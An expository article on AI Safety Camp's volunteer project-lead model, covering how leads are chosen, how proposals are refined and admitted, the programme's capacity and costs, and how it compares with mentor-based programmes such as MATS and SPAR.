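# Early-career project leads and volunteer research teams in AI safety

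## What a project lead does and how the role arose

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online programme in which teams of volunteers work for about three months on projects meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. It now runs once a year, in numbered editions. Manuela García Toro volunteered in the 2025 edition. In the list of teams AISC published afterwards, García Toro is one of four people under Chris Gerrby on a project to enlarge PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. A year later García Toro was leading a project on the psychological harm that chatbots, companion apps and therapy apps may do to their users. The plan, which AISC announced in late 2025, was to review academic studies and real incidents, look at how other industries had reduced comparable harms, and produce a report and two or three prototype interventions. García Toro's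 notice for teammates, on the website of AISC's *11th edition* (the 2026 run), was open to entry-level researchers.

Linda Linsefors initiated the first AI Safety Camp, which took place in 2018. According to its call for 2026 leads, the camp's purpose is "ensuring future AIs are either reasonably safe or not built at all", which is broad enough to include laboratory-style research, policy papers and street protest. Some volunteers come from introductory courses on AI safety. Others are professionals with useful skills but little involvement in the field so far, as Linsefors described them in early 2024 in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a post about the programme's shortage of money. When the organisers were looking for 2026 leads, they had no funds for stipends and said that any late grant would go only to participants living in low-income countries.

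Experienced researchers with time to guide newcomers are scarce in AI safety, and AISC runs largely without them. This may let the field take in more people and give leads practice at running a team. It may also lead to more projects of uneven quality, run by people who can't tell when the work is going wrong. Which is closer to the truth depends first on what a lead has agreed to do, and the organisers define that rather narrowly.

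### Who chooses, who directs, who answers for failure

The project lead chooses the research question. AI Safety Camp's 2026 call allows leads to build on someone else's idea if they understand it and cite the source. In the camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024), Linsefors told prospective leads that they would plan and lead the project, read the applications, hold the interviews and make the final choice of team. When the camp opened its 2023 edition to applicants, it said that the lead (called a "research lead" until the 2026 edition) contributes to the research like everyone else, tracks milestones and sets a new course when the plan breaks down. A team may also have a coordinator, who schedules meetings and checks on individual tasks, though the lead can do this job too.

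A team member chooses among projects, commits about ten hours a week, and then mostly works on a question someone else has set. How much say members have depends on the lead. Jonathan Kallay, whose 2026 project was about consumers' leverage over AI companies, said the participants would negotiate the actual plan between them. Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the programme, wanted each member of a writers' circle to arrive with their own idea for a long piece.

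Organisers are the programme's staff. They comment on proposals, decide which to admit, advertise them and help leads recruit, but they do not direct the research. In an appeal for funds, AI Safety Camp said that organisers guide the leads as they think through and scope a project, and the leads in turn bring on the team. Most of the organisers' help described in the 2026 call comes before the team exists. For that edition, AI Safety Camp planned to have Ellen coordinate the projects for stopping or pausing AI and Robert Kralisch the conceptual and technical ones, while Linsefors stepped back to advise. Organisers sometimes lead projects too. Ellen, for example, led a writers' circle that was one of the projects for stopping AI.

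A mentor, unlike a project lead, is an experienced researcher who guides a newcomer's development as well as a particular project. MATS, a selective full-time research programme, relies on mentors. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes it as a twelve-week sprint with a mentor from a major lab. AISC has no separate mentor role. In the 2024 discussion, Linsefors told a critic who had compared AISC with MATS, "A research lead is not the same as a mentor." Leads may mentor their teams if they like, but their main job is to suggest a project, write the plan and carry it out, which she called much easier than general mentorship. She thought that requiring leads to write a plan, with the organisers' help, and to spend their own hours on the project largely made up for their inexperience.

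The organiser was defending her own programme and gave no data to show that leading is easier than mentoring, but the claim is plausible. A person can know one question well enough to plan three months of work on it without being able to advise a stranger on how to become a researcher. But if leads needn't mentor and organisers don't direct research, nobody in AISC has a standing duty to guide a newcomer's development, and team members get mentoring only if their lead happens to offer it. Applicants could reasonably expect more, because the 2023 announcement promised to connect them with "an experienced research lead", which sounds much like a mentor.

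Observers can also confuse project leads with mentors. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), pooled the public project lists of the MATS, AISC, SPAR and Pivotal programmes, on the view that each project offers a glimpse of the agenda senior people are following. That is reasonable for a MATS mentor's project, but an AISC proposal may come from someone a year into a doctorate.

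Responsibility for failure is the least settled part of the arrangement. The organisers wanted to know that a 2026 lead had the skill, commitment and time to follow through and would not let the team down. That makes the lead answerable to the volunteers, at least morally, though the call sets no consequence for a lead whose project fails. The organisers take on a narrower responsibility for harm by rejecting projects they think will advance AI capabilities more than safety. Team members bear the risk of wasting three months. Linsefors also defended this, writing that participants are adults and that leads have to put enough into the project plan for applicants to judge whether it deserves their time.

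### From occasional mentors to a lead for every proposal

Ellen recalled in 2022 that AISC began differently, with a grassroots first camp in which people who already knew the field submitted proposals and formed teams around a topic. Later editions took in people who had thought less about what to work on. The organisers managed to match at most a few teams per edition with a fitting mentor. Mostly they gave out a list of willing mentors, whom teams could approach once they had chosen a topic.

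Those mentors seem to have mattered little. Charlie Steiner talked to past participants for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) and was surprised by how little they valued the mentoring. Unless a mentor put in long hours, which most did not, the participants made the decisions themselves, and the mentor was "an occasional shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report. This evidence is thin, since it comes from conversations with people who had chosen to attend, but it counts against the idea that the lead model was a decline from well-mentored early camps.

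For the sixth edition, in 2022, the organisers reversed the order, so that mentors first picked open problems and participants then applied to work on them. Midway through that edition, Ellen reported that about three mentors were a little negative about the experience and three others were somewhat to very positive. At least half the teams had ended up pursuing angles that their mentors hadn't planned for. That may have been good for the research, but it means a mentor could set the question and still have little control over what the team did with it. For the next edition, planned as an in-person one in Europe, Ellen was already leaning away from mentors and expected to create about six "research spaces", each around a past participant or reviewer with some experience of facilitating research, who would invite others in.

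The eighth edition, held online in 2023, made that role standard. Each of its 14 proposals had a named lead who was a working member of the team. The question now came from someone who would be there every week, and who no longer had to be established in the field. The organisers explained the move away from established leads by saying they were looking for thoughtful people who might one day become well-recognised researchers, rather than competing with other programmes for scarce mentor time. The same reasoning came up again in the 2024 discussion.

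Not all of the 2023 leads were new to the programme. Ellen and Linsefors each led a project, as did Kralisch, who had not yet taken over the technical side as an organiser.

### Who may lead

Anyone proposing a research project for AISC's 2026 edition needed some research experience, but the organisers set the threshold low. A year of a PhD, a research internship with an AI safety organisation, or a completed AI safety research programme such as MATS, PIBBSS or an earlier edition of AISC was enough. Other research experience could also count.

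Because AISC's own alumni meet the formal requirement for leads, a volunteer can join a team in January with no background in AI safety, finish in April, and qualify to lead by the time the next round of proposals is due in September. García Toro's place on the 2025 team would have been enough to qualify. The organisers also judge the plan and the person, so meeting the requirement does not guarantee a place, but AISC can in principle train its own leads within a year.

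A separate rule applies to projects that aim to stop harmful AI development. Their leads must have overseen work in the same area or submit a solid plan to recruit and rely on teammates who have. The organisers give the example of a project to organise tech workers to build collective bargaining power, whose lead would need experience of such organising. The rule was new; in its call for the 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp had asked all leads for research experience.

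Campaigners must have overseen something or have teammates who have, whereas researchers need research experience but not management experience. For many research leads, their AISC team could well be the first they direct.

Some leads are senior, and the organisers say they welcome senior researchers if the format suits them. Nell Watson led a project in 2023 and another in 2026, the second growing out of Creed Space, an open research platform. Ellen had helped run the programme for years before leading the writers' circle. The announcement of the 2026 projects lists each lead's name and a summary of the work but not their career history, so it can't be used to estimate what share of leads are senior. At least two of the 27 projects, Watson's and Ellen's, had leads who had also led in 2023, and other leads may also have had previous experience.

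A project lead may also have to direct volunteers with substantial professional experience. Erik Leklem was leaving a US government career in national security and international affairs when he joined Ananthi Al Ramiah's 2026 project on public movements for responsible AI. He called AI Safety Camp (AISC) "a great community for newcomers to AI safety" in a comment accompanying a donation to its fundraiser, so the praise comes from a supporter. His background shows that a newcomer to AI safety may already be well into a career.

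### The yearly calendar and the twelfth edition

The 2026 edition ran to the following timetable, with the dates for team applications as the organisers later revised them:

- 28 September 2025: deadline for leads' first proposals
- 19 October: deadline for refined proposals
- 1 November: accepted proposals go online and team applications open
- 23 November: team applications close
- 21 December: deadline for leads to choose their teams
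- 10–11 January 2026: opening weekend
- 12 January to 19 April: teams work on their projects and meet weekly
- 24–27 April: final presentations (preliminary dates)

Project work at AISC begins fifteen weeks after the first deadline and lasts fourteen weeks. The programme takes about three months for a team member but closer to seven for a lead, who spends the first half planning and recruiting. Some teams continue after the presentations, although the organisers advise against promising this at the outset.

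The programme was still running in late 2026. Early that year the organisers sought up to $126,000 for the basic costs of a twelfth edition, including their own salaries. Larkin's map of programmes, dated 4 November 2026, lists applications to join AISC teams as open from 13 to 29 November, a later and shorter window than the year before. If those dates held and the rest of the calendar follows the previous pattern, leads are interviewing applicants in early December, and their teams will start work in January 2027.

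## How much capacity the model adds

The case for letting relatively inexperienced people lead projects starts from a shortage of experienced mentors. Newcomers to AI safety learn research partly by working with someone who already does it well. There are few such researchers, and each can guide only a handful of newcomers properly, so programmes built around them turn most applicants away. An open call for leads also reaches people with no reputation in the field. More leads allow more teams, each with room for several volunteers.

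### Linsefors's argument and the contrast with MATS

Linsefors made a similar argument in early 2024, in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. A critic had guessed that funders might have good reasons to pass over AISC. MATS was now more prestigious, the critic wrote, so AISC probably didn't attract the best people and might not use mentors' time efficiently. Linsefors said she would recommend MATS to anyone who could get in, but she thought it couldn't scale. After MATS had taken the top applicants and mentors, she wrote, dozens of people were still able and happy to mentor, and hundreds were still worth mentoring. AISC could reach them because anyone could apply to lead a project, including "research leads you've never heard of".

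She then said that to think only programmes like MATS were worth running, a person would have to believe that only the top talent matters and that these programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. She suspected that the first belief was wrong but wasn't sure. She called the second "kind of insane" and pointed out that some AISC participants later get into MATS. She added that a part-time online programme suits people who can't take time off for a full-time one.

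This argument works well against the view she describes, but few donors need that view to prefer funding MATS. They can accept that MATS misses good people and still expect the next dollar to do more there than at AISC. For the open programme to be worth its cost, the people MATS missed have to join AISC and benefit from their three months there. The participants who went on to MATS are evidence that this happens, although some might have got in on a second attempt anyway.

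### The arithmetic of places

The number of team places in an edition is the number of organisers, times the projects each can handle, times the team members per project. While fundraising for its 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp told donors that two organisers could host 25 projects and three could host 35, or 12.5 and 11.7 projects per organiser. Teams in the 2025 edition had about five members each, not counting the lead. At that size, two organisers can offer about 125 team places and three about 175, or about 150 and 210 people including leads.

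In practice, staffing has been close to the plan. AI Safety Camp (AISC) had two staff and 159 participants in its 2024 edition, which it described as its fewest staff and most participants ever. A count during that edition recorded 130 participants on 26 projects, or 13 projects per organiser. AISC planned to have two organisers for its 27 projects in 2026.

The lead model's effect is easier to see over several years. The table uses AI Safety Camp's statistics on each edition. It leaves out the in-person editions and the 2020 edition, which moved online at short notice.

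| Edition | Organisers | Teams | Members who joined (leads not counted from 2023) | Teams per organiser | Members per organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 12 | 22 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 2022 (online) | 4 | 13 | 45 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 2023 | 3 | 16 | 65 | 5.3 | 22 |
| 2024 | 2 | 29 | 122 | 14.5 | 61 |
| 2025 | 3 | 31 | 156 | 10.3 | 52 |

Some of the rise in members per organiser comes from a change in how AISC counted members. In 2023 it left 38 external collaborators out of the count, and from 2024 it stopped distinguishing them from team members. Including them raises the 2023 figure from 22 members per organiser to 34. The 2024 figures also make the programme look larger than it was, since five projects were cancelled and only 108 of the 122 members appear to have stayed to the end. The table also counts all organisers equally, though some surely worked many more hours than others.

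Each AISC organiser was responsible for about three times as many teams in 2025 as in 2022, though both editions were online. The most likely explanation is that project leads now do work that organisers used to do. AISC recorded 258 interviews with team applicants for the 2025 edition, and three organisers could hardly have held them all on top of their other work.

### Organiser time, and then a shortage of leads

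This calculation does not include mentor time. In 2024 AI Safety Camp said that giving individual feedback on every project proposal was very staff-intensive and "the biggest bottleneck in our system". The workload depends on how many people apply to lead projects, including those who are turned down. For the 2025 edition, 51 people applied, or 17 for each organiser. The work also has to be done quickly. For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp promised everyone who applied to lead on time at least one individual call and help improving their proposal from the organiser whose ideas were closest to it, all within about three weeks.

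Most of an organiser's year goes to work other than proposals, however. An organiser of AI Safety Camp told a potential donor that they spend more than half their time on general communications and logistics. An assistant with no research background could take over much of that, whereas commenting on a research plan needs someone who understands it. Stipends for participants would also help. The camp's fundraising plan for 2026 had a $300,000 tier that would pay stipends and raise the number of projects to 40, partly because the organisers expected people with stipends to need less of their attention.

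Team places are cheap. Paying two organisers $30,500 each to run 25 projects costs $2,440 a project, or a little under $500 a place, before any stipends. A third organiser would have added ten projects for another $30,000, or about $600 a place. The true cost of the work is higher, because these salaries are low and the organisers had run the 2024 edition without funds.

Hiring more organisers would expand the programme only until it ran short of leads. In 2025, 418 people applied to join teams and 156 joined. To take all the applicants in teams of five, AISC would have needed about 84 leads, but only 51 people applied to lead. Four or five organisers could have handled all of their proposals at the planned rate. As Linsefors points out, many more people meet AISC's threshold for leads than could mentor at MATS, but the number who apply is still modest, though it rose from 22 in 2023 to 40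 in 2024 and 51 in 2025.

AI Safety Camp's capacity may fall in its coming twelfth edition. In its funding appeal, the camp said it intended to evaluate the research assumptions behind proposals more rigorously, which will take more organiser time per proposal. It planned to seek another organiser only if it reached the upper funding tier, between $126,000 and $180,000.

### Project places and expert judgement

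These places give volunteers contact with a project lead, but not necessarily much mentorship. AISC requires leads to spend at least ten hours a week on the programme. If the leads of all 27 projects in 2026 did so for fourteen weeks, they put in about 3,800 hours in total. But a good mentor also notices when a question is badly posed or an exciting result comes from a flaw in the dataset, and learning to notice such things usually takes years of research. A lead who is one year into a doctorate may have very little of that judgement to offer.

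Larger teams make the gap wider. In AI Safety Camp's published list of 2025 teams, one project has three names and another, on interpreting models that process numerical time series, has 23. A lead who sets aside five hours a week for teammates could give four people an hour and a quarter each, but 22 people less than fifteen minutes each. Counting only places, having 22 teammates instead of four is a gain of 18, and it costs the organisers almost nothing.

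Some AISC teams do get expert mentoring. In 2025, Abram Demski, an established alignment theorist, led a project in which he gave a talk on his research agenda most weeks and met individually with four team members. Two of them co-authored the paper on his approach. Those four people got roughly the mentoring a MATS fellow hopes for because Demski chose to lead a project.

AISC therefore adds many project places but probably little expert judgement. The places are still worth having. Tristan Williams, a former lead who commented on AISC's 2026 appeal, thought he probably lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. AISC had judged his application largely on the idea. Two of his team members later went from being interested in AI safety to focusing on it, though Williams said he had no idea what would have happened otherwise.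 On this account, AISC gave people a reason to start working on AI safety and colleagues to work with, both of which a field short of mentors can offer without using any of the mentors' time.

The leads' 3,800 hours are roughly two years of full-time work, not counting the months of planning and recruitment, and they could have spent that time on their own research. With five members to a team, each promising ten hours a week, as the lead does, a lead receives five volunteer hours for every hour put in. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of the lead's time goes into explaining tasks, checking work and chasing volunteers. Linsefors reported that leads were very happy with the arrangement. Someone with no research post might otherwise be working alone and unpaid, so they may give up less than a senior researcher would.

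The trade may get worse as AI systems take over routine research work. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field needs. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would want fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with research taste and strategic judgement. They also found that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. A lead who can hand the coding to an AI agent has less use for five beginners, who also need more help recognising the agent's mistakes.

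### Are mentors still scarce?

MATS has grown considerably since Linsefors called it unscalable. In the winter of 2023–24 it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. For the summer of 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, nearly twice as many places and five times as many mentors. The podcast BlueDot Stories describes plans to make the programme another ten times larger.

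SPAR grew even faster, from 46 projects in the spring of 2025 to more than 130 a year later, with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind, RAND and Apollo Research. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees in the autumn 2025 round alone, about twice the number of team members who joined AISC that year. SPAR asks mentors for as little as two hours a week and typically looks for the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar. That is slightly more experience than AISC requires, but completing MATS would qualify a person for either programme. SPAR's mentors are its project leads, so it has recruited several times as many leads as AISC has, from an overlapping pool.

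Ryan Kidd of MATS gave figures on the supply of mentors in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) and the discussion below it. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing by half each year. MATS accepted every applicant to mentor in the summer of 2022 and 27% of them for the winter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, its acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% to 4.3%. Plenty of people are willing to mentor, as Linsefors had said, but people whom MATS considers good enough remain scarce. MATS explained that in an earlier selection round, advisers scored each prospective mentor out of ten. It generally accepted those with seven or more and took some between five and seven to vary the research.

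Employers in the MATS interviews reported the same shortage of senior people who could supervise others. They said they could take on only a limited number of juniors before quality suffered, even when they had money to hire, so they looked for recruits who needed little supervision. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, and as a mentoring programme it has an interest in the conclusion. But the people interviewed were describing their own hiring, and more training places at AISC or SPAR would not end a shortage of supervisors inside organisations.

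AISC's organisers no longer base their case on a shortage of mentors. In the 2026 appeal they wrote that many programmes now trained newcomers and that the field's bottlenecks had "shifted to salary funding and org management". They asked for support mainly on the grounds that AISC was cheap to keep going, costly to restart and open to unconventional ideas.

### Whether a few well-mentored people matter more

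Linsefors's critic had a more basic objection than prestige. The critic argued that a small number of researchers produce most of the valuable work, so funders should look at the total value of the research a programme produces, not the number of people it brings into the field. Linsefors agreed that this was important. She answered that AISC had some very successful alumni, and that having none would count heavily against the programme, but she was unsure how successful they would have been without it.

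If a few people matter enormously, the value of an open programme depends on whether they already have the talent or need to be trained. If the talent is mostly there already and selection is poor at spotting it, 150 cheap places give 150 more chances to catch someone whom everyone else turned down. But if good researchers come mainly from long work with a good mentor, places without one add little, and the field should concentrate its mentors on the most promising people. Kidd leans towards the second view. He says that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with "a scarce group of mentors", who teach much that is hard to put into words.

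On selection, the evidence favours Linsefors. MATS (2026) analysed its own admissions data, including a summer 2026 round in which about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. In three earlier cohorts, all the application data combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A timed coding test predicted who got in but was unrelated to mentors' ratings. Only admitted applicants have ratings, and they vary less than the whole pool, so the analysis can't show that rejected applicants would have done as well. Still, with eighteen applicants for each offer and a process this noisy, MATS must turn away many people as good as some of those it takes. Kidd had already said, when the acceptance rate was about 15%, that many rejected applicants were very proficient.

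There is less evidence that an open programme develops such people once they join. Some of the strongest testimony that it does comes from Lucius Bushnaq, who gave AISC €5,000 when it was short of money. He thinks he might never have become an AI safety researcher without the camp, and that MATS and similar programmes are far too small for the field's needs. He wrote that a much larger AISC couldn't replace MATS but might do for many more people what it did for him. However, Bushnaq attended in 2022, when established mentors proposed the projects. After a brief look, he was impressed that projects under the new leads seemed no worse on average, but his own experience isn't evidence about teams with an inexperienced lead.

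Growing the field may also do harm. One commenter on Kidd's essay argued that a field that attracts many weak applicants can't easily filter them out later, because people who feel entitled to its money and jobs learn to look good to whoever is judging. The commenter believed that the median MATS participant had got worse over several cohorts. Kidd disagreed, citing better mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores, and he expected a larger field to do more good even if its average researcher were weaker. Another commenter thought that multiplier effects were "difficult to get and easy to overestimate", since newcomers tend to drift towards easy, useless problems. That worry applies more strongly to AISC, where the person leading them may be fairly new too.

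Kidd responded to the fear of dilution by saying that funders and more advanced programmes can keep their standards high. But an open programme relies on someone at a later stage to sort the candidates, usually a senior person with little time. According to the MATS interviews, employers most value having worked with a candidate themselves or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust. The analysis of MATS admissions likewise found that references from AI safety organisations carried more weight than any other kind. A volunteer who does excellent work for an unknown lead at AISC can show employers that work, but the recommendation comes from someone the employers don't know.

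## How a proposal is improved and admitted

AISC's organisers also have to decide whether to trust people they don't know. Every autumn they receive proposals from would-be leads with little reputation in the field. They rely heavily on each applicant's written plan, which they help improve before judging it.

Plans became this important when the camp adopted the lead model. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (2025), Linsefors recalled that participants in the first five camps brainstormed projects together after they were admitted, and that the members of some teams turned out to share goals only superficially. Now applicants can read the plans before they apply, so a team starts with a shared direction. Linsefors thought something was lost when volunteers stopped helping to invent the projects, but that the change was worthwhile.

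### The proposal template

AI Safety Camp's proposal template begins with a short summary and ends with a list of the skills the team will need. Applicants write their proposals with potential teammates in mind, because the final version goes on the public website. The organisers mostly don't explain which mistake each field is meant to prevent, but it is usually easy to guess.

The summary has to be 50 to 200 words long. Someone who can't describe a project at that length may only have a topic so far. The longer description covers the theory of change, the chain of steps by which the result would reduce risk from AI. This should catch interesting questions whose answers nobody would act on. The organisers also ask what has to be true of advanced AI, or of society, for those steps to work. For example, one project on AI Safety Camp's 2026 list is to design markets in permits for large training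 runs and test them in a simulation where monitoring is unreliable. That work is useful mainly if some government decides to limit such runs, and writing down this assumption helps the lead consider how likely it is.

Applicants then set out the project's steps, especially the first. If the plan says only "study deception in language models", the team won't know what to do when it starts work. A backup plan keeps three months of work from depending on one dataset or one result. Applicants also consider the most and least ambitious versions of the project. Beginners tend to plan too much, and the least ambitious version is what the team can still finish if the code takes twice as long as expected or two members leave. Considering the most ambitious version helps applicants notice the opposite mistake, a project so modest that even complete success would lead nowhere.

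Every applicant names an output, such as a paper, a code repository or a web tool, and says how the team will share it. Without a planned output, a team can read and discuss for three months and produce nothing that anyone else can use. The downside risks field is for harm to the world, and the organisers tell applicants not to list ordinary setbacks there. Work meant to improve safety can still cause harm. It might help companies build more capable systems, or spread information that is dangerous in the wrong hands.

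In the acknowledgements, applicants credit contributors and name any writing that influenced them, which gives some idea of whether they have read earlier work. The rest of the template is about the team. A team normally has three to five people, including the lead, who states how many hours a week they will commit. Applicants list the skills every member needs, the skills they would like but may not find, and any skills the project needs that they lack themselves. Considering missing skills in October may keep a team from finding out in March that nobody can do the statistics. A lead may delegate jobs such as scheduling to a teammate, but has to step in if the teammate doesn't do them.

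Applicants don't have to say what result would convince them that their idea is wrong, or when they would give up on it, though this would be useful to know. A backup plan helps when something fails in an obvious way, such as a model that won't run, but it helps less when an experiment appears to succeed because of a flaw in the data.

### Comments, a call and a second draft

For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp judged only the refined version of each proposal. Besides the guaranteed call, the organisers helped mainly by commenting on the applicant's document, and how much they could help depended on the number of applicants. They also planned to ask for feedback from former leads and up to a handful of other people they trust.

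Outside reviewers matter because two or three organisers can't know every subject. The 2026 projects include short videos about losing control of AI, survey experiments on public messages, a model of how an international treaty might come about, and methods for finding rare behaviours in AI agents. In 2024 AI Safety Camp publicly asked for volunteers to comment on proposals in particular research areas. A former lead can also warn an applicant about what a subject expert may overlook, such as how little a part-time team gets done in its first few weeks.

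Judging the second draft is kinder to people who have never written a proposal, and it shows the organisers how an applicant responds to criticism. Rejected applicants also benefit from the feedback. But a good final draft may owe a lot to its reviewers. An applicant who adds a control group because an organiser noticed it was missing may still not spot a badly designed experiment later, when no organiser is checking.

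The organisers judge the refined proposal on four criteria:

- Theory of change: if the project succeeds, how does it make the world safer?
- Plan and fit: is the plan well thought out, and can a remote team carry it out in three months?
- Downside risk: what harm could the project do, above all by speeding up AI capabilities, and how will the lead limit it?
- The lead: does this person have the skill, commitment and time to follow through?

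These were much the same in AI Safety Camp's call for leads for its 2024 edition. Ellen added in *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* that projects to pause or stop AI should be considerate of other communities' concerns about the technology.

The theory-of-change criterion assumes the project will succeed, so applicants needn't estimate their chance of success. Nor do they have to argue that their project is a better use of five people's time than someone else's. Projects are also limited to three months, and as Steiner pointed out in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, a short fixed length suits projects that resemble engineering and discourages the flailing around that conceptual research involves.

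### A worked example: TinyEvals

Jett Janiak's TinyEvals is one of four accepted proposals from 2024 that AISC offers applicants as examples. Janiak wanted to find out systematically what TinyStories, a family of small language models, could do (*AISC project TinyEvals*, 2023). The models were trained only on children's stories written by ChatGPT. They have between 1 and 33 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and write simple but coherent English.

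The theory of change began with policies that restrict an AI system according to how dangerous it is and how well its developers can show that it is aligned, meaning it pursues what people intend. Behavioural tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but Janiak thought that testing for alignment would require understanding how a model works inside, which nobody yet knew how to do. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, might supply the method. But researchers in that field usually chose to study behaviours that looked approachable or interesting, so they could miss the hard problems. Trying to explain everything a very simple model does would expose those problems.

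Explaining everything was too much for "a small team of junior researchers working part-time", as Janiak put it. The team would only find and describe the abilities, and other researchers could then work out the mechanisms. The plan went as follows:

1. Take the weakest model and record how probable it considers each correct next word in a set of stories kept for testing.
2. Look at the cases where the model was right and confident, and pick out the simplest and most common pattern, such as repeating a character's name or knowing when to end a quotation.
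3. Set those cases aside and look for the next pattern, then move on to a stronger model and look only for what is new.
4. Try to break each supposed ability with altered or invented examples, turn it into a test, and run the test on every model.
5. Start writing a paper in the second month.

The attempt to break each finding is a good sign, because the template doesn't include that kind of check. Janiak was also a strong candidate, having trained at MATS under Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, and led or mentored two projects. Linsefors and three others had commented on the proposal. Janiak conceded a small risk that the tools would help capabilities research, and promised to consult senior researchers before sharing the work widely. However, the proposal had no separate backup plan. Janiak had limited the risk of failure by narrowing the scope, and otherwise said only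 that the paper's structure and message would depend on the findings.

The output looks rather different from the plan. In 2024 a group called delphi-suite released Delphi, a set of tools for training small language models, and credited it to Janiak and eight others. The group's documentation doesn't mention AISC, but the lead, the dataset and the year all match those of Janiak's AISC project. One of the nine is an A. Rigg, presumably the Alice Rigg who led another AISC project that year. The group has also published a cleaned version of the stories, a series of small models it trained itself, one with only about 50,000 parameters, and the probabilities that several of these models gave to words in the stories. Calculating those probabilities was the first step of Janiak's plan, carried out here on new models. The group asks users to cite the software, and its documentation doesn't point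 to a paper on what the models can do.

The team had planned to write a catalogue but seems to have built tools and models instead. Janiak chose TinyStories partly because the models and data were already public, yet the group ended up cleaning the data and training its own models. Perhaps the originals were harder to work with than they had looked, or perhaps the team could attempt something bigger because it had nine people rather than the three to five Janiak had planned for. Interpretability researchers may well find the tools useful, though they would have to do the cataloguing themselves. The work also continued past the official end, since delphi-suite updated some of its data on 15 May 2024, more than two weeks after the final presentations.

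Anyone reviewing this plan in autumn 2023 had good reason to accept it but little chance of predicting what the team would make. Some other projects also changed from their original plans, as AI Safety Camp warned its audience before the 2024 presentations.

### The bar for admission

In the 2024 discussion of AISC's funding, Linsefors said she accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a theory of change that worked under some reasonable and self-consistent assumptions, and not too much downside risk. She filtered hard only for whether the lead had thought about AI risk and why the plan could make a difference. She discussed this with every lead whose project she handled.

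Her reasons were partly personal. She had tried many ideas in AI safety, started more projects than she finished, and changed her mind often enough to be very unsure which approach was right. She also thought there was a significant chance that the solution to alignment is something nobody has thought of yet, and that the only way to explore is to let people follow their own ideas. This is a good argument against rejecting a project because its premise is unfashionable, but it doesn't justify admitting an original project with a poor method, since a badly run test won't show whether the idea works.

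For AISC's 2024 edition, the organisers turned down a third of the proposals for restricting AI and a fifth of the rest. When they raised money for the following edition, they listed a lack of selectivity among the ways AISC might fail. They said they had been working as volunteers and had settled for good enough, and wanted more time to question leads and evaluate plans. They also reported that a person who had earlier evaluated AISC for two grant-makers guessed he was "not currently super interested" in most of that year's projects. The remark is second-hand, and he was too busy for a proper review, but it suggests that at least one outsider would have chosen differently.

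The organisers have since become more selective, or have received weaker proposals. According to AI Safety Camp, Kralisch reviewed 31 proposals for the 2026 edition and accepted 19, rejecting nearly two in five. The change may have begun a year earlier, when the number of people applying to lead rose by eleven but the number of teams rose by only two. This comparison is rough because one person can submit several proposals. The bar is still much lower than the one MATS now sets for its mentors.

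AI Safety Camp told applicants to its 2026 teams that every project had a plausible theory of change "under some reasonable assumptions". It added that views in the field range from alignment being not too hard to alignment being impossible, and that its projects reflected this diversity. These assumptions can't all be true. If alignment is impossible, projects that try to align AI will fail however well their leads run them, and if it is not too hard, campaigning to stop AI may be a poor use of time. Admission therefore means that a project makes sense under its own assumptions, and applicants still have to judge whether those assumptions are right.

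A project can also be reasonable at every step and still have a small chance of mattering. The lead of one 2026 project wants experts who aren't engineers to be able to run AI safety evaluations. Easier access should bring in more experts, who should make the evaluations more mature, which should lead to better decisions, which should reduce risk. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 24%. Those odds are fine if success would matter a great deal, but AISC doesn't require leads to estimate them.

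In a comment that AI Safety Camp (AISC) used in its fundraising for 2026, Ariel Gil argued that volunteers are well placed to start neglected projects with a high potential impact, "even if some projects will fail (hits based)". Gil's own project succeeded: Gil works at AI Standards Lab, which grew out of a 2023 AISC project. Investors who take this approach usually lose only their own money, but five volunteers on a failed AISC project can put in 700 unpaid hours between them.

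### What a plan can reveal

A reviewer can see from a plan whether the lead can break a question into steps, has read the earlier work and is realistic about what a part-time team can do. The reviewer can tell much less about how the lead will react to a surprising result or to a teammate who stops turning up. A tidy document also counts for less than it did in 2023, because a language model can now fill in the template fluently. The call is harder to fake, since an organiser can ask why the applicant chose one method over another. Even so, MATS collects far more information about its applicants and still predicts their later ratings poorly, so AISC's organisers probably can't do much better with a document and a call.

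Linsefors wrote that a few leads had ignored her explicit warnings and left their projects partly open so that their teams could help decide what to do. She would like to see more of this, but she thinks it is harder to do well and would set higher requirements for such leads. The organisers admitted at least one project of this kind for 2026, Kallay's on consumers' leverage over AI companies. Applicants to such a project learn little from the proposal about what they would be doing, and depend even more on the lead's judgement.

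### Whether applicants can judge for themselves

Linsefors's reply that participants are adults who can decide for themselves is convincing as an argument about fairness. A volunteer risks about 140 hours, knows better than any organiser how else they would spend that time, and may learn something even if the project fails. The same argument gives organisers a reason to decide about harmful projects themselves, because volunteers can't agree to faster progress in AI capabilities on everyone else's behalf.

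It is much less convincing as a way to keep out poor projects. Applicants can tell whether a topic interests them, whether the steps are clear and whether they have the skills. To judge TinyEvals, they would also have needed to know whether researchers had already explained patterns such as the repeated names, and whether findings about tiny models carry over to large ones. Many people join AISC to learn such things. Janiak quoted two researchers in support of the approach, but a newcomer would be unlikely to know who disagreed. Some applicants may not compare projects at all, because AISC lets them submit a single generic application that covers every project.

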